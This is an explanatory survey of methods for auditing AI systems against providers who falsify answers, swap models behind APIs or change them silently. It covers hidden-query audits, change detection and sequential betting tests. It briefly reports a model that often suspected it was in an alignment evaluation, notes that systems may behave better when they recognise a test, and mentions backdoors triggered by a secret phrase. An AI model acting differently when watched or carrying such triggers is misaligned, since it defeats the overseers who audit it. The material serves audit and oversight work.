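*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 Reuters investigation into Meta's public library of advertisements. Japanese regulators were searching the library for scam advertisements. Meta tracked their search terms, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the scams it found. The regulators' search results then appeared free of scams, although Meta hadn't adopted the more expensive remedy of systematically verifying advertisers.

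A provider can pass an audit of selection rates by falsifying a few answers. Let d be the true gap between two groups' selection rates, ε the largest gap the auditor allows, and n_min the number of queries about the smaller group. To pass, the provider has to change at least (d − ε) × n_min answers. If the audit covers 200 men and 200 women and the gap exceeds the limit by one percentage point, the minimum is two of the 400 answers.

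### Comparing official answers with ordinary use

The simplest defence is for the auditor to pose as an ordinary user and compare the answers with the official ones. *On the relevance of APIs facing fairwashed audits* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a simulation of a video site with 1,000 creators. The site paid a third of them $0.10 per view and the rest $0.01. The auditor required the more popular of two creators to earn more in at least 80% of comparisons. The true figure was 77.6%, but the site hid the breach by understating the earnings of 20% of the better-paid creators in its official answers.

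The auditor could also work out a creator's earnings from the public pages of their videos. With about 200 queries divided between the two sources, the auditor had a 96% chance of finding at least one contradiction. The margin of error on the fairness measure was still 10%, wider than the gap between 77.6% and 80%. So the auditor would probably catch the site lying but might not be able to prove the unequal pay.

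The simulation assumed that the public pages were accurate and that the auditor knew exactly how they related to the official figures. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that if the auditor can check every official answer this way, the public data are enough for the whole audit. An auditor who needs the official answers therefore can't check all of them. The defence is weakest for information that users never see, such as the scores of rejected job applicants.

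### Checking against answers known in advance

An auditor without a second source may still know roughly what honest answers look like. For example, an auditor of a system that removes harmful posts could collect posts that people have already labelled as harmful or harmless. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) propose treating a provider as dishonest if its answers disagree with such labels more often than a good model's answers would.

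The labels have to stay private, so a public data set is unsuitable. If the provider knows which sets of answers the auditor would believe, and at least one of them is also fair, it can give the auditor a fair one.

The labels must also be accurate enough that an honest provider passes the audit, and they must contain a gap between the groups. Without that gap, a provider can change its answers to look fair without moving them away from the labels, and in the paper's model the chance of detection is zero.

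The researchers tested the method on American census records, where models predicted whether people had jobs, and on photographs of celebrities. Providers could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, nearly always the whole original gap. The researchers then set a detection threshold based on the accuracy of the best available model and increased the number of queries from 100 to 5,000. When the task was to recognise smiles, the gap that a provider could hide fell towards zero. In the other three tests, providers could still hide some of the gap however many queries the auditor made.

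Smiles are easy to recognise, so honest providers' models make few mistakes and false answers stand out. On harder tasks, false answers are difficult to tell from ordinary errors. If honest providers' models get between 10% and 20% of 400 answers wrong, a provider whose model makes 40 errors can add ten false answers and still look typical.

### Hiding the audit questions

Godinot and colleagues propose to stop the provider from learning which questions count. Their method, published in August 2026, works as follows:

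1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate questions.
2. The provider answers all of them and makes a cryptographic commitment to the answers, so it can't change them later.
3. The auditor looks up the answers to a random subset by private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that prevents a database's owner from learning which entries someone has read.
4. The auditor calculates the gap between groups from those answers. The subset includes a few questions whose honest answers the auditor already knows, from independent labels or from using the service as an ordinary customer. If any of those answers is false, the auditor has caught the provider.

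If the provider falsifies m of n answers and the auditor knows k of them, the chance of detection is:

1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

Here q is the chance that the provider can't recognise a question with a known answer. With q = 0.8 and 50 known answers, a provider that changes two answers out of 400 has an 18% chance of being caught.

Godinot and colleagues applied the formula to models trained on three data sets, supposing that each provider wanted to hide half of its gap. The rates below are calculated, not observed in real audits:

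| Data and groups compared | Known answers | Detection, questions visible | Detection, questions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal records, by race | 5 | 11% | 21% |
| Criminal records, by race | 50 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit-card defaults, by sex | 50 | 20% | 36% |
| Hateful posts, by language | 50 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Detection is hardest in the last row because the gap was under one percentage point and the smaller group made up only 8% of the posts, so a provider could hide the gap with very few false answers.

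Hiding the questions makes a dishonest provider choose between a higher risk of detection and a higher risk of failing the audit. In the criminal-records example, the share of falsified answers rises from 2.8% to 5.6% because the calculation assumes the provider removes its whole gap instead of half, as a safety margin against an unlucky choice of questions. A provider willing to take more risk could remove half the gap across all the candidate questions. It would falsify no larger a share of its answers than before and be no easier to catch, but it would fail about half of all audits.

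After the initial preparation, the cryptography takes little time. Looking up one entry took about a millisecond in a database large enough for a million yes/no answers, and under four seconds in one of eight gigabytes. The provider's main extra work is answering the additional questions, which in these tests meant twice as many as the auditor used.

A provider can still falsify answers throughout the candidate set, since it knows what the set contains. The set also has to resemble real use, or a provider could behave well on it and badly elsewhere.

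### The dispute over access

All these defences suppose that the auditor sees only answers. Casper and colleagues consider that too little for a rigorous audit. Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms professionally, replied on her blog in mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). She takes their five objections to black-box audits in turn:

| Objection, as O'Neil restates it | O'Neil's reply |
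|---|---|
| Auditors don't gain a general understanding and may miss unusual inputs | Auditors can use all the historical data, which show how the system treated real people |
| Auditors can't study parts of the system separately | An audit should establish whether something is wrong, not where |
| A system can pass the tests despite flawed reasoning | The reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes a good range of tests |
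| Methods of explaining a system's answers are often unreliable | They are, so auditors should test for harm instead |
| The results give little help with repairs | Repairs are an engineer's job, and an auditor who did them would have a conflict of interest |

The disagreement is partly about the purpose of an audit. If the purpose is to find out whether a hospital's software treats black patients worse, O'Neil is right that an auditor needn't know which component is at fault. Casper and colleagues also want audits to help prevent failures, and knowing the cause is useful for that.

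The two sides also mean different things by "black box". O'Neil gets historical data from companies, sometimes because a regulator insists on it, while Casper and colleagues' black-box auditor has only the answers to queries. An auditor with complete records of past decisions has much more information, so O'Neil's experience doesn't show that queries alone are enough.

Her reply on unusual inputs is the least convincing. If a hiring tool rejects everyone with a foreign degree, but nobody with one has applied yet, the historical data contain no trace of the fault. A query would reveal it if the auditor thought to test a foreign degree, and reading the code might also reveal it. Historical data are much better for measuring harm to large groups that already use a system, as in the audits O'Neil describes.

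Cen and Alur propose settling such disputes case by case. They treat black-box access as the minimum, and what else the auditor needs depends on the requirement being tested. For example, an auditor testing for a minimum impact ratio of 0.8 needs the system's answers and a realistic mix of applicants, but not the system's code.

An auditor can't tell from a system's answers alone what a company intended or whether its developers followed good practice. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as "likes" when ranking posts. The company's own researchers later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen how the ranking system was designed could have asked Facebook to justify that weight from the start.

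However, information about how a company built a system can't replace access to the system itself, because the same data and training method can produce models that behave differently. The clinic's auditor might need to query a frozen copy to test the clause about surnames, and to examine the learning procedure and its history to check that the software updates as announced.

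## What a passed audit shows about rare failures and later versions

Suppose an auditor gives a frozen copy of the clinic's software 300 invented patients who have opted out of messages, and it messages none of them. If the software broke the opt-out clause for 1% of such patients, the chance of 300 clean results would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

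If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials, and one in a million takes about 3 million. One failure in 300 trials raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%, and the auditor then needs about 475 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%.

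A system can pass an audit without a failure and still fail many times in use. A system that fails 0.2% of the time has a 55% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. If it makes 10,000 decisions a day, it will fail about 20 times daily.

Simple software can answer 3 million queries quickly, but a person often has to judge each answer. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues report in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) that developers commonly test language-model products on 10 to 50 cases. Fifty cases without a failure would put the failure rate below about 6%, but only if they were a random sample of real use.

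### Dependent and unrepresentative cases

Suppose the 300 invented patients are really 30 patients with ten spellings of each name. If the software treats all ten spellings alike, the auditor has only 30 independent trials, and the bound rises from 1% to 9.5%.

The cases must also resemble real use. Suppose 5% of patients who opt out do so by phone, and the auditor tests only patients who opted out online. The software might ignore every phone request, so the overall failure rate could be as high as 6%. Testing more online cases would not reveal this. Passing a test is also weak evidence about ordinary use if a system behaves better when it recognises a test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

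Even with perfect cases, the bound applies only to the frozen copy. As with the pricing logs, one run is a single trial of the learning procedure. One clean trial gives almost no information about the procedure, because it only puts the chance of producing a faulty rule below 95%.

### Updates that keep the audited property

If an audit covers only the exact model tested, a firm can't improve the model without losing its pass. Yan and Zhang's 2022 work on fairness audits allows an update if the new model gives the same answers to the audit questions. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, object that this rule permits hardly any change, because those answers nearly determine the whole model.

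They ask instead which updates keep the audited number the same. In their main case the number is the gap between two groups' selection rates:

1. The firm gives the auditor a random sample of cases with the current model's decisions.
2. It tells the auditor which family of models it may switch to, such as small neural networks.
3. The auditor estimates the current gap and looks for models in that family whose gap is within ε of it. Ajarra and Basu call these models the "prospect class".

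Suppose a hiring tool selects 20% of men and 15% of women, and ε is one percentage point. A new version that selects 30% of men and 25% of women qualifies because the gap is still five points. A version that selects 20% and 12% doesn't qualify, because its gap is eight points. A version that selects 18% of both is fairer, but it doesn't qualify either, because the definition requires the gap to stay within ε of the original. A version that selects 15% of men and 20% of women does qualify, because the measure ignores which group is ahead. A regulator would probably prefer to approve every version whose gap is below a maximum.

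The data needed grow with the range of updates the firm wants to keep open. For a list of N candidate models, finding one that qualifies takes on the order of this many cases, where δ is the permitted chance of error:

(18/ε²) × ln(8N/δ)

With ε and δ both at 0.05, that is about 53,000 cases for ten candidates and 136,000 for a million. A longer list of candidates therefore increases the number of cases fairly little, whereas halving ε quadruples it.

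Most families contain infinitely many models. Ajarra and Basu measure such families by how many different gaps they can produce on a small set of people. With two men and one woman, a flexible enough family can select any of the eight possible combinations of people, but these give only five different gaps (−1, −½, 0, ½ and 1). The resulting measure, the SP (statistical parity) dimension, is never larger than the standard measure of how hard a family is to learn from data. The number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to the SP dimension, and no number is enough for a family with unlimited flexibility.

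In small experiments, they audited a simple model and considered replacing it with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 cases, the estimated gap was off by about 0.8 percentage points on student data and 2.3 on American criminal records, which is a large error if the permitted gap is five points.

The same idea also works for a system that learns, because its designers often know which rules it can learn. For instance, the clinic's software meets the 65% attendance requirement whenever it sends message B with a probability of at least 0.5. An auditor could approve that whole range, then use the log to check that the probability stayed inside it. The approval would lapse if patients began to respond differently to the messages.

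### Whether an interface still serves the same model

Many firms build products on a language model that another company runs. They exchange text with it through an interface called an API, so they may not notice when the model changes. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, list examples from 2025. Rogue employees or faulty updates altered the hidden instructions of Grok, the chatbot on X, three times. Faults in Anthropic's infrastructure went undetected for weeks and degraded some of Claude's answers. At their peak, these faults affected 16% of requests to one model.

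*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) concerns changes like these, made without intent to deceive. The provider keeps a dated model name and regards the model as unchanged, but the configuration may no longer be the one that someone evaluated. This differs from fraud, in which a provider bills for one model and secretly serves a cheaper one.

The basic test, described in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), compares answers from the API with answers from a trusted copy by counting how many words or parts of words differ between pairs of answers. If answers from different sources differ much more than answers from the same source, the models are probably not the same. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that this test detected compressed versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. It also found large differences between unaltered copies of the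 same model running on different software, which can cause false alarms.

A provider might also recognise the test and send its requests to the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a method designed to avoid detectable query patterns. It ranks each answer from the API among answers to the same prompt from a trusted copy of the real model. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely.

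Honest providers use different settings, so a test needs to tolerate those differences without missing a substitute. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, do this as follows:

1. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and scores how surprising each of the API's answers would be coming from it.
2. The auditor adjusts the copy's temperature until the answers are, on average, no more surprising than expected. This absorbs settings that shift all the answers together.
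3. The auditor counts the answers that are still extremely surprising, and compares the count with a limit based on 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. To measure detection, the researchers replaced 10% of the advertised model's answers with real answers from other models. These are the detection rates with 200 requests when the advertised model was Qwen3.8-27B:

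| Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

In the last case, the detection rate on long answers stayed at or below 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced. So the test is good at catching a crude swap, but a pass doesn't rule out that some answers came from the previous release. The test costs less than $0.16 in API charges, but the auditor needs a copy of the advertised model, which many companies don't release.

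Chauvin and colleagues detect changes to a model without needing a copy of it. At the lowest temperature, a model normally gives the same first word each time it receives the same input, but for some inputs two words are almost exactly tied and the model may give either. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. To find such inputs, the auditor sends random texts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. The auditor later sends them again and checks whether the answers have changed. The researchers tried the method on 131 services, found such inputs for most of them, and estimated that it costs about a thirtieth as much as other methods that use only the model's text output.

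The method detects that something changed, but as *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) points out, it doesn't establish which model was there at the start. The change may also be harmless, such as a new graphics processor. For a system meant to learn, like the clinic's, a test for any change would flag every update. The auditor instead has to test whether the behaviour still meets the requirement.

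### Betting against a claim

Suppose the clinic claims that its software fails on at most 1% of records, and an auditor wants to check every record as it arrives. Repeating an ordinary test every month makes a false alarm likely. If each monthly test independently has a 5% chance of failing a compliant system, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 months is 64%.

The auditor can bet against the claim instead. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1, multiplies it by 10.9 at each failure and by 0.9 at each record without one, and rejects the claim if the stake ever reaches 20. If the failures come at records 10, 20 and 30, the stake moves like this:

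| Record | Result | Stake afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | no failure so far | 0.39 |
| 10 | failure | 4.2 |
| 19 | no failure since record 10 | 1.6 |
| 20 | failure | 17.8 |
| 29 | no failure since record 20 | 6.9 |
| 30 | failure | 75.3 |

The auditor rejects the claim at record 30.

If the true rate is exactly 1%, the bet is fair, because 0.01 × 10.9 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 1. At any lower rate, the auditor loses on average. Suppose 1,000 auditors each start with a stake of 1, bet against a compliant system, and stop if their stake reaches 20. Fair or losing bets can't raise their combined stake above 1,000 on average. If more than 50 of them reached 20 on average, their stakes alone would exceed that total. So at most 5% of compliant systems ever fail, however often the auditors look. This is Ville's inequality.

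The argument requires only that the chance of failure on the next record is at most 1%, whatever has happened so far, so the records don't have to be independent. The test therefore works for a system that changes after every patient, provided that the claim covers each version and not just their average.

The auditor can also change the multipliers along the way, but must fix each bet before seeing the record and keep it fair under the claim. The choice of multipliers affects whether the auditor detects a false claim, and how soon. Multipliers of 10.9 and 0.9 suit a system that fails about 11% of the time. If the system fails 3% of the time, three times the permitted rate, the stake tends to shrink under these multipliers, and the auditor may never reject the claim. With multipliers of 2 and 0.99, the auditor would detect a 2% failure rate, but typically only after about 800 records. A low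 stake is therefore not evidence that the claim is true, since the auditor may just have bet badly.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, train a neural network to choose the bets. A certified model and the current one answer the same prompts, a program scores each answer for a property such as toxicity, and the network bets on how the two sets of scores will differ. The auditor can allow a small difference without raising an alarm. The researchers removed the safety training from three open models to produce ten altered versions of each. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time, with false alarms below 5%.

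They warn that the test isn't designed for highly isolated changes. A model changed to misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret phrase would have almost the same average scores as before. The limits that sample size puts on detecting rare failures apply here too, and frequent checking doesn't help if none of the test prompts contains the phrase.

### When a good system deteriorates

After a long clean record, an auditor using the simple bet is slow to detect a rise in the failure rate. After 300 records without a failure, the stake has shrunk to about 0.00000000000002. If the failure rate then jumps to 10%, the auditor needs about 250 more records to reject, compared with about 30 for an auditor who starts afresh.

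One remedy is to start a new stake of 1 at every record and add up all the stakes. The alarm will then eventually go off by mistake, but a threshold of 1,000 guarantees an average wait of at least 1,000 records before a false alarm. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) extends this to text and images, using a sample of earlier records to estimate what is normal. The guarantee then holds only approximately, though 30 earlier records were enough in the paper's tests.

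The monitors were tested on clinical notes that an AI tool had drafted for a hospital's rheumatology department in the 60 days before and after a known update. Monitors that learned what to look for detected the update faster than those that used a fixed measure. One version used a language model to suggest what had changed, and found that after the update doctors were making fewer edits to restructure notes or cut redundant text. This matched the doctors' own accounts. The change was an improvement, which the alarm alone would not have shown.

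### Auditors who choose cases as they go

An auditor can also use betting to look for weaknesses. In the framework of Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, the auditor tests the claim that no group above a certain size (5% of cases in their experiments) has accuracy below a chosen level. The auditor picks a group of cases, bets that the system does badly on it, sees one result, and decides where to look next.

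To declare a pass, the auditor needs a second bet, which tests the opposite claim, that the auditor's own search will find a failing group within an agreed number of cases. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully reject this claim before the auditor has examined that many cases, since the search might still succeed. A pass then means that this search found no problem. It is evidence that no problem exists only if the search would eventually find any problem that existed.

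In an experiment with science questions, researchers gave a simulated system a weakness in chemistry. Auditors who followed a plan fixed in advance often passed the system, while those who learned from earlier answers found the weakness more often. An auditor who knew where to look needed only 15 to 25 cases to find it.

They also audited a real system that extracts facts about patients' housing, drug use and other circumstances from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An audit of average agreement with a pass mark of 83% would have passed this system. The adaptive auditor concentrated on the categories with low agreement, even though it was not given the category labels.

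### Several branches at once

If the clinic has ten branches, an auditor can keep a separate stake for each. The usual way to allow for ten chances of a false alarm is to raise the threshold from 20 to 200. This wastes evidence when many branches have a small problem. Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, compare it with averaging the stakes, multiplying them, and a balanced version that takes the mean of the average and the product:

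| Stakes at ten branches | Largest (needs 200) | Average (needs 20) | Product (needs 20) | Balanced (needs 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at 500, nine at 0.5 | 500 | 50 | 1.0 | 26 |
| All ten at 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 58 | 30 |

The product misses a fault at one branch because the other nine stakes drag it down, while the largest stake and the average miss a slight fault everywhere. The balanced version catches both. (Multiplying is valid only if the branches' results are independent.)

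Bharti and colleagues found the same pattern with a medical-image model. When its predictions were biased for most of the ten types of scan, the product and the balanced version rejected fastest. After they corrected the bias in all but one type, the largest stake and the average were fastest, and the balanced version was nearly as fast. A rejection shows that at least one branch or type of scan has a problem, but doesn't identify which.

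### Fairness audits with limited outputs

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) studies how many queries an auditor needs when a gap of up to five percentage points is allowed. The audited models predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. The auditor drew people at random and stopped after reaching a verdict or making 4,000 queries.

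When the true gap between men and women was 17 points, the auditor needed about 190 queries on average to reach a verdict. When the gap was nine points, the auditor needed about 2,350, and a quarter of the audits ended without a verdict. Using the model's raw scores instead of its yes/no decisions cut the average for the nine-point gap to about 700 queries, but the auditor was then measuring a gap in scores, which isn't quite what the rule limits.

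The researchers also compared men and women who actually earned more than $50,000. One model had a gap of 7.5 points between them, and the audit reached no verdict 80% of the time. "Inconclusive" is a reasonable answer so close to the limit, but a regulator has to decide in advance which side an inconclusive result counts against. The method compares likelihoods and, unlike a test based on betting, has no exact guarantee on its error rate. Pitsiorlas and colleagues treat its stopping thresholds as working rules.

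### Spot checks after release on offline tests

Companies increasingly use stored test cases, without a live experiment on users, to decide whether to release a change. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, analyses a rule under which a company releases a change if it produces a large enough gain on those cases, drops it if it produces a large enough loss, and otherwise runs a live experiment.

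Under such a rule, a company stops running live experiments on changes that score well, so it no longer learns whether high scores lead to good results. If they stop doing so, the data from the remaining experiments may look the same as before. The bank has a similar problem because it learns about repayment only from the people it lends to. Schultzberg's remedy is also to randomise, by running live experiments on a random share of the changes the company would otherwise have released without one.

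The link may be weak from the start. Schultzberg took 183 headline experiments from the news site Upworthy and had a language model rate how informative each headline was. Differences in the ratings explained only about 2% of the variation in the headlines' effects on clicks. The rule would have required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale to release a headline without a live experiment, so every headline needed one. The ratings measured informativeness, not appeal, so the result illustrates well how a rule can prevent release on poor evidence, but it doesn't show that offline tests are generally useless.

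### Yearly and continuous audits

Illinois will require large developers of frontier AI to have an independent audit every year from 2028. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the law, signed in July 2026, as the first such state requirement.

A yearly audit that tests only the current version misses most versions of a frequently updated system. If the clinic updated its software weekly, the auditor would test one version in 52. If a fault appeared at a random time, the next audit would be six months away on average, whereas the bet above would detect a 10% failure rate after about 30 records.

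But continuous testing needs a steady supply of records and someone who can promptly tell which ones are failures. It works much better for a clause about messages to opted-out patients than for a question such as whether a developer properly investigated a safety incident. To answer that, an auditor has to read documents and interview staff, which is hard to do after every update. The clinic could use both, with a yearly examination of its learning procedure and records, a running bet on each clause that can be tested from the log, and an extra audit whenever a bet reaches its threshold or the software moves outside the range approved in the last audit.
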